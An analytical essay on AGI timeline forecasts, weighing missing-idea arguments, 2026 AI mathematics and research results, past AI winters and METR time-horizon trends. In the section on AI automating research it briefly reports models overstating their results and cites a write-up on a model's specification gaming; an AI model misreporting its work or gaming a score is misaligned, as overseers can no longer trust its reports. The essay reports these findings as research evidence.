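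The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is less specific about the missing idea. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that the solution must include symbol manipulation, the explicit handling of facts and rules used in ordinary computer programs, at 80%. He cited a study with 442 authors that found larger language models did better on some measures but not on others, and concluded that further progress would take new approaches as well as scale. He added that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, with whom he often clashes, agreed that scale alone was unlikely to be enough. LeCun favours systems that learn to predict how the world changes and use those predictions to plan. He thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but won't be a language model.

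Marcus sets a low bar for a paradigm shift, however. A system that combined a language model with a memory for storing and looking up explicit statements would count. Engineers might build something like that quickly, so a person could accept Marcus's 90% and still expect AGI soon. In 2022, Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by 2029. That was a firm claim about the next seven years, but not about the decades after them.

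### Benson-Tilsen's case for a long wait

Benson-Tilsen does argue for a long wait, on the grounds that general intelligence probably depends on several algorithmic ideas. Computers don't come with those ideas, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge, so before looking at any evidence we should expect AGI to be a long way off. Benson-Tilsen sees no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas. That leaves us fairly uninformed about the date, with some reason to lean earlier. An uninformed forecast should be spread out, and Benson-Tilsen treats "spread out" as meaning the same thing as "long".

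Defenders of broad timelines also reason from ignorance, but Benson-Tilsen gave AGI only a 3% to 10% chance within about 10 to 15 years, according to a comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). The two sides disagree about how far the range of dates extends. Benson-Tilsen's range is later because it rests on the premise that several large ideas remain to be found.

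Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between originating an idea and copying it to explain why current AI systems may not be evidence that researchers already have most of these ideas. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the concept, so they originate it even though billions of people had it before them. Language models get the concept from text written by people who already had it, so their fluency about chairs is weak evidence that they could have formed it alone.

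Benson-Tilsen thinks many people saw that language models were more general than anyone expected, but missed that writing a good essay takes less general intelligence than anyone expected. Under *Views on when AGI comes*, Benson-Tilsen compares this to the arrival of search engines, when someone who didn't know that people had written the results might have been amazed that a computer could produce excellent poetry after a few keystrokes.

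Text also leaves out most of the thinking behind it. Mathematicians publish their proofs but almost none of their false starts and discarded hunches, so a model trained on proofs gets little information about how people discover them. Evolution also had richer feedback, because it could favour any genetic change that made a brain more successful over twenty years of life, whereas AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks.

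### Demski's answers

Benson-Tilsen had called it unjustified to infer from the tasks AI has mastered that it will also master the creative ones it hasn't. In their 2025 dialogue, Demski gave up extrapolating from school grades but offered other support for that inference.

Demski agreed that the language models of 2025 needed far more data than people do and coped badly with unfamiliar questions. They could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but they made basic mistakes once a question departed from the textbook, and their proofs of new theorems usually assumed the conclusion. Demski thought larger models or better training could fix these faults, partly because of the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, the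 models matched GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Benson-Tilsen asked what this was supposed to show, since GPT-2 is far worse than current models. Demski replied that the budgets were small, and that Demski would once have thought even this result impossible for a transformer.

They also disagreed about an experiment in which a language model was given only the inputs and outputs of an unknown function and could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski took this as a small sign of creativity, but Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a label to concepts it already had.

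Demski's best objection was that the reasoning about the pile of steel would make the first bridge look distant even while engineers were building it. Benson-Tilsen accepted that builders make a bridge far more likely, but answered that nobody can predict when it will be finished to within a few years without knowing what a first bridge requires and how much of that the builders have worked out. This seems right, but by the same reasoning Benson-Tilsen can't say that the builders will take decades without knowing how much they have left to do.

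Mateusz, who attended a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, compared it to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen could name a shortcoming of language models and Demski could propose a fix, but after enough rounds Demski should expect there to be others that nobody has named yet. In his view, anyone who expects superintelligence soon needs a general understanding of intelligence that deals with all of these shortcomings in advance.

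Demski answered that developers who fail to make AI more capable can try again as often as they like. In AI safety, by contrast, the first problem that people overlook might kill them. This is a good reason to think that developers will eventually succeed in making AI more capable, but it is little help in predicting when, because that depends on how many problems they have to solve and how long each one takes.

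Demski's other answer does affect the date. AI could become useful for AI research while it still has shortcomings, and it could then overcome those much faster. Demski argued that the field has always had more ideas than it could implement. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take graduate students 30 years to build, and AI could cut that to a few weeks. Benson-Tilsen doubted that AI would speed up the important part of the research by much more than a factor of two. Benson-Tilsen thinks the ideas that matter come from long struggles with a problem, and doesn't think the big AI companies are looking for them.

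By the end, Demski's estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2030 had fallen from about 50% to about 30%. Companies had made a major change to their training methods only about once every two years. At that rate, they would make one or two more before AI would have to be speeding up research substantially, and Demski wasn't sure that one or two would be enough.

### Counting the missing ideas

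Demski and Benson-Tilsen both think that AI needs more ideas. If bigger training runs were the only change, Demski would give superintelligence at most a 10% chance by 2030. They disagree about how big the ideas need to be. Demski counts new training methods, which had been arriving every two years. Benson-Tilsen means ideas that most researchers never have and a lucky one has once in a lifetime.

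A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that ideas of the right size arrive at random, one every *w* years on average. Over *t* years we should expect λ = *t*/*w* of them, and the chance of getting at least *n* is

1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ<sup>n−1</sup>/(n − 1)!).

If one idea is found every nine years on average, λ is 10/9 for the next ten years. If one idea is missing, the chance of finding it in that time is 1 − e<sup>−10/9</sup>, or 67%. If three are missing, the chance of finding all three is 10%.

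| Ideas still missing | One every 4.5 years | One every 9 years | One every 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 67% | 28% |
| 2 | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 38% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

*Chance of finding all the missing ideas within ten years.*

Demski's rate of one idea every two years gives a 92% chance of at least one more idea in the five years after the dialogue, a 71% chance of at least two, and an 11% chance of at least five. So even at this fast rate, a short forecast depends on AI needing only a few more ideas.

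The table assumes that researchers find the ideas one after another. If separate groups searched for three ideas at the same time, each with an average wait of nine years, the chance of having all three within ten years would be 0.67³, or 30%.

When someone is unsure how many ideas are missing, their forecast depends on where their range ends, as it did for Anna and Ben. Suppose the missing ideas are the only obstacle and one arrives every nine years on average. Someone who considers zero, one, two and three missing ideas equally likely gets a 52% chance of AGI within ten years, while someone who spreads belief evenly from zero to nine gets 21%.

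Confidence that an ingredient is missing matters less if only one idea is missing. On the same assumptions, Marcus's 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift gives a 70% chance of AGI within ten years if the shift takes one idea, and 19% if it takes three. The writer Scott Alexander, Marcus's opponent in the 2022 debate, put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 60%, which would give 80% with one idea and 46% with three.

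A long forecast of this kind therefore depends mostly on the number of missing ideas and the rate at which they arrive, and people who say that an ingredient is missing seldom give either. Benson-Tilsen says "several", which even at the nine-year rate could mean a 31% chance within ten years or one below 1%, depending on the number. People usually state openly that something is missing, but the number meets the tests for a smuggled assumption because it is hidden, the forecast is very sensitive to it, and there is little evidence for any particular value.

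Assuming that no ingredient is missing is just as substantive a premise. A forecaster who extends current trends to AGI assumes either that nothing is missing or that whatever is missing will be found on schedule. One argument for this comes from Raemon, who suggested in a comment on *Views on when AGI comes* that creativity mostly consists of combining concepts. On that view, the models already had nearly all the tools of a moderately clever person and mainly needed more persistence and a better sense of when their thinking had gone wrong. That may be true, but it is a theory of intelligence and needs evidence as much as Benson-Tilsen's does.

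### Does a new paradigm mean a long wait?

In his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how big the missing idea would have to be. He treats AI methods as a family tree and looks for the most recent ancestor that language models and AGI would share. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models and the transformer, which date from 2017.

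Alexander then applies Lindy's rule to the age of each discovery. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important discovery in about nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and five years. Even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore take the next few years seriously.

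This is a good answer to anyone who goes straight from "language models aren't enough" to "not for decades". As an estimate, it depends heavily on which discovery Alexander picks. Applying the same rule to his other landmarks gives a much wider range:

| AGI needs another idea as big as | Date | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2024 | 8 months |
| Training on human ratings | 2022 | 16 months |
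| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 20 years |

Alexander chose the two middle dates because the critics he names think the field went wrong at those points. Benson-Tilsen would probably choose an earlier one. The list also includes only discoveries that led to today's language models, so it leaves out ideas that people looked for and never found. Neuroscientists have searched for the cortex's learning algorithm for decades, and if that is the missing idea, we should apply Lindy's rule to the age of their search. Davidson's list of ambitious technologies had the same weakness.

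Alexander considers the objection that ideas get harder to find. He replies that fields also attract more researchers, which has tended to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI has grown unusually fast, so he expects progress to beat Lindy's rule and treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait. But the gaps in his own list vary widely. Modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, and the transformer came seven years after that. The later gaps are shorter still, though perhaps only because the later discoveries are smaller.

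The extra researchers may not be looking for a new paradigm either. Alexander himself says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing one while language models keep improving with scale. If so, most of the field's growth has gone into improving language models, and that growth is no reason to expect the search for an alternative to speed up. He thinks that when scaling stops working, the companies will try the proposals they already have and find a replacement within months. That assumes one of those proposals is good enough, which someone who thinks the idea is hard to find would deny.

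Alexander is more convincing about how long a new idea would take to use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. A company that believed in a new method in 2030 could quickly use it to train a model the size of a human brain. This only helps if the method runs well on the chips companies already own. But Byrnes, who expects a very different method, thinks it would need hardly any computing power. So the claim that AI companies would be slow to use the missing idea has little support, even among people who are sure an idea is missing.

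### The mathematics of 2026

Demski worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. It helps that Benson-Tilsen listed three things language models probably wouldn't do within a few years: come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, and match current models' performance using 300 times less training data.

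Advance predictions of this kind are hard to write. Benson-Tilsen had earlier proposed removing every trace of angular momentum from a model's training data and testing whether the model could learn to reason about it from a few examples. Nick Tarleton, commenting on *Views on when AGI comes*, thought a near-future model might well pass. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this wouldn't be very surprising and called the example underspecified, because mathematicians had built up the concept gradually and it was unclear what else would have to be removed.

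Mathematics has since provided a better test. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems from most areas of the subject. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems given to the company's model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results are important enough for a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

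The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, followed on November 20. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it with the company's internal Claude models. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. Nobody had written down the proofs, and the faulty proofs that Demski complained about in 2025 no longer represent what AI can do. The models also did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples. djbinder finds that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The computer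 scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), takes for granted that the 372 papers contain clever new ideas, and expects mathematicians who understood those ideas to use them further.

They also weaken one of Byrnes's comparisons. To explain how a fairly simple idea about intelligence could go undiscovered for so long, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had proved despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since helped to prove it, so people's long failure to solve a problem is now a weaker reason to expect it to stay unsolved much longer.

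But people had already stated these problems precisely, and solving a stated problem is different from finding a new concept that changes which problems people study. Benson-Tilsen's prediction was about concepts. New proofs may well contain some, but counts of solved problems don't measure how many, or how good they are. The results also don't show how much data a model needs. OpenAI's model failed on about nine problems in ten, but failure hardly matters in mathematics, unlike in most fields, when an attempt takes few resources and a computer can often check the answer. Of the results, 42% came with a complete formal proof. But someone with an idea for a new learning algorithm may have to train a large model to find out whether it works.

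### Can AI find what AI is missing?

In a more relevant test, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human researchers' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI models' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

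This is evidence that new ideas about AI are hard for AI to find, and counts against Demski's hope that AI would soon take over the remaining problems. The human method only improves existing training, and is a much smaller idea than those Benson-Tilsen has in mind. But the result isn't evidence that AGI needs a larger idea, or that people would be slow to find one.

It also covers only one method and sets a demanding standard. Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded, so the models were competing with one of the human ideas that worked. Most human researchers given the same task might have fallen short too.

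Another test came out the other way, perhaps because of the human work it used for comparison. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, far less than a normal research project takes. The agents could also test an idea with about half an hour of training and improve their scores on established benchmarks step by step. Together the two tests suggest that AI agents already do research well when they can try many ideas quickly against a clear score, but have trouble matching the best results of longer human research.

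Competitions to train small models as fast as possible show how quickly this could change. In an image-recognition competition, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments such as shortening the training schedule, while the newer Fable introduced new ideas, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* credits people with deep contributions to a similar competition for language models, such as Muon, a 2024 training algorithm that cut training time by 21%. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

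None of these results tests continual learning, one of the more specific candidates for a missing ingredient. A model capable of it would keep learning from experience after its main training ends. In the 2025 dialogue, Demski accepted that a trained language model could learn very little beyond what it picked up from the text in front of it. Three hours on a mathematical problem or a series of short training experiments gives a model little chance to show whether it can learn a job over several months, as a new employee does.

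Someone can therefore accept all the evidence from 2026 and still believe that continual learning is missing, but they would need a further argument to get from that belief to a long forecast. Commenting on *Views on when AGI comes*, Tarleton thought that a clever design for continuous training might need fairly little conceptual progress. Benson-Tilsen thought that continuous training by existing methods would fail because the model would still be much too slow to form new concepts. On Tarleton's view, one modest idea is missing, and the table above gives a 67% chance within ten years even if an idea is expected to take nine. Benson-Tilsen's view requires a larger advance, of unknown size.

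The rate at which ideas arrive may be changing too. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's contribution to the research. If large ideas also came twice as often, one every 4.5 years, the chance of finding three within a decade would rise from 10% to 38%. However, METR measured overall capability, and many small improvements can double the pace of that without large ideas coming any faster. The higher pace also depends on companies continuing to pay for research on this scale.

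## Past AI winters as a guide to the future

AI research has been through two winters, and some people with long timelines expect a third.

### The two winters

The first boom followed the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had both attended, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997.

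Machine translation lost its funding first. US agencies had hoped to use it to read Russian science, but in 1966 an expert committee told them that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI methods worked on toy problems but failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Britain then stopped funding AI research at most of its universities. The US defence research agency, now called DARPA, also cut its AI grants in the early 1970s, when Congress wanted it to fund work with clear military uses. Funding recovered around 1980, after about six years.

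Funding for AI returned because of expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules supplied by human specialists. One checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, which believed the system saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and hold conversations, and Britain and the United States responded with programmes of their own. But expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, because cheaper ordinary machines had caught up. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

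Recovery from the second AI winter took longer. Funding returned gradually during the 1990s, often for research that avoided the name "AI". The present boom dates from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin.

### What the failed predictions show

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more careful prediction than Simon's in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, retells it in the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, then extended the trend in computing power and found that supercomputers would match it in about 2010. Even two errors in the same direction would have moved that date by only about seven years. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

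Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. Moravec had a graph only for computing power. The second AI winter began a year before his book came out and lasted for much of the period the book covered, yet computing power grew almost exactly as he expected. The winter may have slowed the growth of knowledge, but the forecast would have been unsound even if the winter hadn't happened.

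In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. If people in every decade predict human-level AI in about twenty years, their predictions are little evidence of when it will arrive. That is a good reason to discount a confident forecast from within the field, but it doesn't establish a later date to use instead.

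Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history for Open Philanthropy in 2016, thought people often exaggerate the early optimism. By his account, it peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful commercial software. So only the first winter followed a period when prominent researchers were predicting something like AGI.

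### From winters to a long timeline

The argument from past AI winters is that the present boom resembles earlier ones, which ended in collapse, and that another collapse would delay AGI by many years. It also depends on a premise that people seldom mention, that the collapse will come before AGI does.

Both earlier booms ended in collapse, but two cases can support very different forecasts. Two winters have begun in the 70 years since 1956. If winters start at random at that rate, the chance of one starting in the next ten years is 1 − e<sup>−20/70</sup>, or 25%. If we count booms instead, two out of two have collapsed, and Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 chance that the third will too. The second figure doesn't specify when the collapse would come, so AGI might arrive first. The first boom lasted about 18 years and the second about seven, and the present one has lasted 14, so the lengths of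 the earlier booms don't narrow the forecast much either.

The premise that this boom resembles earlier ones is weaker. In the 1960s and early 1970s a few government agencies paid for most AI research, so a critical report and a change of policy could end it. Companies spent much more in the 1980s, but mainly on one kind of product that was difficult to maintain. Today more than a billion people use AI, and customers pay to use it for many different tasks. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. In November the company raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Funding would now collapse only if many customers stopped paying, or if investors decided that revenue from customers would never cover the cost of building the next systems.

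The second of these could happen. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and much of that is a bet on revenue that doesn't exist yet. In a Bank of America survey in October 2025, 54% of fund managers said that AI stocks were in a bubble. Investors' opinions can also change quickly. According to Fortune, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the flotation and were about 45% above it by December 4. A company with fast-growing revenue can still be a bad investment if its costs grow faster or its competitors force prices down.

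Some evidence also suggests that AI is less useful in ordinary work than in tests, which was the problem with expert systems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures published by OpenAI and Google on their own employees' use of AI with estimates based on METR's tests. Both measure the length of task, in the time it takes a person, that AI completes 80% of the time. The test-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

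Naam acknowledges that some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible, which would make AI look worse than it is. Customers have also kept buying AI despite the gap. But if investors are paying for AI that can do a week's work unsupervised, and companies find they can rely on it for only 15 minutes, disappointment like that of past AI winters is possible.

However, a bubble can burst without causing an AI winter. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value and many internet companies failed. But internet use kept growing each year, and the fibre-optic cables laid during the boom remained in place. If AI companies failed, the data centres they built would also remain, although chips go out of date much faster than cables.

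### Would a collapse delay AGI?

Researchers kept working through both winters. Paul Werbos described how to train neural networks by backpropagation, the method still used today, in a 1974 thesis. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to read handwritten digits, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network design that Google later used for translation. Nobody knows how much sooner these ideas would have come with more money. But the winters cut funding more than they slowed progress, and some of the work behind the present boom dates from them.

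A fall in investment would slow AI research more directly now than in 1990, so the record of past AI winters is less reassuring than it would have been then. A researcher with a new idea in 1990 needed a salary and a workstation, while today's progress comes partly from training runs that only a few companies can afford. When Davidson's formula measures progress by compute, ending the rapid growth in compute in 2030 roughly halves the chance of AGI in the next ten years but does not eliminate it.

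How much a collapse in investment would delay AI also depends on what AI still lacks. If it mainly needs more computing power, losing investment would slow progress substantially. If it needs a new idea that leading companies aren't looking for, as Benson-Tilsen believes, then cutting funding for language models would barely slow the search and might free some researchers to join it. So people who expect a long wait because an idea is missing can't also add the full delay of a winter to their timelines.

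### Does every exponential flatten?

A milder version of the argument is that AI progress may be about to level off by itself, without a collapse, because exponential growth always slows eventually. In 2026 this became a dispute about METR's graph, in which task lengths had been doubling about every seven months.

METR measures an AI system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, mostly in software, at which the system succeeds half the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes.

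In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania proposed a different reading. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's data with an S-shaped curve,

h = γ/(1 + e<sup>−(δ₁d + δ₂)</sup>),

where h is the horizon, d is a model's release date and the other symbols are constants chosen to fit the data. The curve first grows almost exponentially, then slows and approaches a ceiling of γ. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where h is exactly half the ceiling. Their best fit put that point at June 6, 2025, eight months in the past.

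Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. But they chose the S-curve to minimise that error, which depends most on the few models with the longest horizons. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling the same weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they had no later data to test the curves on.

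The curve also implied a ceiling below roughly four and a half hours if it passes near GPT-5, which was released two months after the supposed inflection point and has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The fitted data ended with a model from November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out later that month with a horizon of about five hours, and METR had published a measurement for it in December.

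Newer models exceeded the curve almost immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both released one on the day the paper appeared, according to FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was above the ceiling. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, but by early March already thought that was much too low.

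Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting because it includes a reason for the slowdown. It treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason through a problem before answering. In this model, the first curve's inflection point was in November 2024 and the second's would be in June 2026. Progress would match METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten unless someone made another breakthrough.

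That hasn't happened either. On November 20, METR published results from a new set of longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task systems can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Ge and colleagues had offered their models as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, but a later version of their paper, for a machine-learning conference, has the bolder title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

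Scott Alexander puts the episode first in a list of badly timed predictions in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar power's growth, but both trends continued. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, as the airspeed record's did, but argues that it needn't end when somebody happens to be looking at the graph. He asks anyone who predicts that AI will stop short of some level either to explain what will stop it or to use Lindy's rule, which gives a 22% chance that a trend dating from 2019 will end within two years.

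Alexander picked these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so the examples can't show how often people who predict a slowdown are right. Moravec would belong on a list of the opposite errors, because he extended a trend correctly but was still wrong about what it was supposed to predict.

### Is extending the trend an assumption too?

Critics answer that a trend isn't an explanation. Anthropic's revenue grew 300-fold in three years. Another three years at that pace would bring it to $9 trillion, and three more to $2.7 quadrillion, over twenty times what the world now produces in a year. Nobody expects this, because everyone knows something about what limits a company's sales. If we know less about what limits AI, the critics say, we should be less sure that the trend will continue.

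Ge and colleagues make a more specific version of this point, which holds even though their curves failed. They think the exponential is made of separate advances, each of which starts fast and then runs out. Someone who extends the line is therefore assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on time, which is the same kind of premise as the claim that nothing is missing from current methods. Breakthroughs have arrived on time so far, but that doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

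Long and short timelines both need a causal account of AI progress to say much about the distant future. Over the next year or two, however, a forecast that the trend will continue needs one less than a forecast that it will bend. A trend that has lasted seven years through changing methods is some evidence about the eighth, even if nobody fully understands it, while predicting a bend this year requires evidence that something is different this year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why the trend data alone can't provide that evidence. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

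The measurements are also less certain than the smooth graph suggests. METR's older tasks had become too easy to separate the best systems, and by May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the figures for how long people take on the tasks, and found that these could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for fast growth is much stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon.

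Equal growth on the graph doesn't always mean equal progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's older tasks was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend. But their finding matters for predicting the date of AGI from future time horizons, because nobody yet knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks that take people months or years.

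Nearly all of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that when METR first published the graph, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks, the half most like real work. The November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models are improving here too. METR rated the best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Progress in the kinds of work that matter most for AGI could therefore flatten without showing up in METR's main trend, but so far the judgement tasks give no sign of this.

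### How far a winter moves a forecast

Suppose a forecaster who ignores winters has a median timeline of 12 years and an 80% interval of 6 to 24 years, with the same kind of skewed distribution as in the earlier example. Now add some chance of a winter that begins in three years and lasts ten. It might halve the pace of progress or stop it completely, which would be worse than either past winter.

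| Chance of a winter | If it halves the pace | If it stops progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37%, median 12 years | 37%, median 12 years |
| 25% | 31%, median 13 years | 28%, median 15 years |
| 75% | 19%, median 16 years | 10%, median 20 years |
| Certain | 13%, median 17 years | under 1%, median 22 years |

*Chance of AGI within ten years, and median wait.*

The rate of past winters suggests a 25% chance of another winter, which makes the median forecast one to three years later. It also extends the late end of the forecast. If the winter stops progress, the 80% interval becomes about 7 to 28 years. A forecaster who gives past winters no weight is therefore being careless.

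AI winters can't produce a long timeline by themselves. A ten-year winter delays AGI by at most ten years, even if it is certain to come and nobody makes any progress until it ends. Someone whose median is 2060 therefore needs another reason to think AGI would take until around 2050 or later even without a winter. For someone who expects AGI in four years, a winter that starts in five would probably come too late to matter.

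## Long forecasts that state their assumptions

Some long forecasts don't assume another AI winter. Ege Erdil published one in April 2025, and Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published a far more extreme one two years earlier. Readers can change the numbers in both forecasts, which helps show which assumptions make them long.

### Erdil's economic trend

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do every job that people can do remotely, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten.

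Erdil complains that people with short timelines extend a trend in how impressive AI seems, without knowing how impressive it must become to do the jobs that people can do from home. He prefers to extend the trend in revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and estimates what revenue would correspond to full automation. In the United States, wages for these jobs come to about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling that up to the world, with an allowance for countries that have fewer such jobs, gives roughly $20 trillion.

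At the growth rate of early 2025, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in annual revenue in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen since early 2023 by a steady amount, about $20 billion each quarter, rather than by a steady percentage. He also points to internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. If Nvidia's revenue kept rising by the same amount each quarter, it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion, which he considers too pessimistic. He settles on a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

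Erdil says the exact figure doesn't matter to his conclusion, because any slowdown would produce multi-decade timelines. That isn't right. If the growth rate falls by a fraction *x* with each doubling, every doubling takes 1/(1 − *x*) times as long as the one before. Nvidia had about seven doublings to go in early 2025. If the first took a year, the total wait in years would be

1 + 1/(1 − *x*) + 1/(1 − *x*)² + … + 1/(1 − *x*)<sup>6</sup>.

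| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Wait from early 2025 | Wait from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 15 years | 10 years |
| 30% | 26 years | 14 years |
| 50% (a straight line) | 127 years | 45 years |

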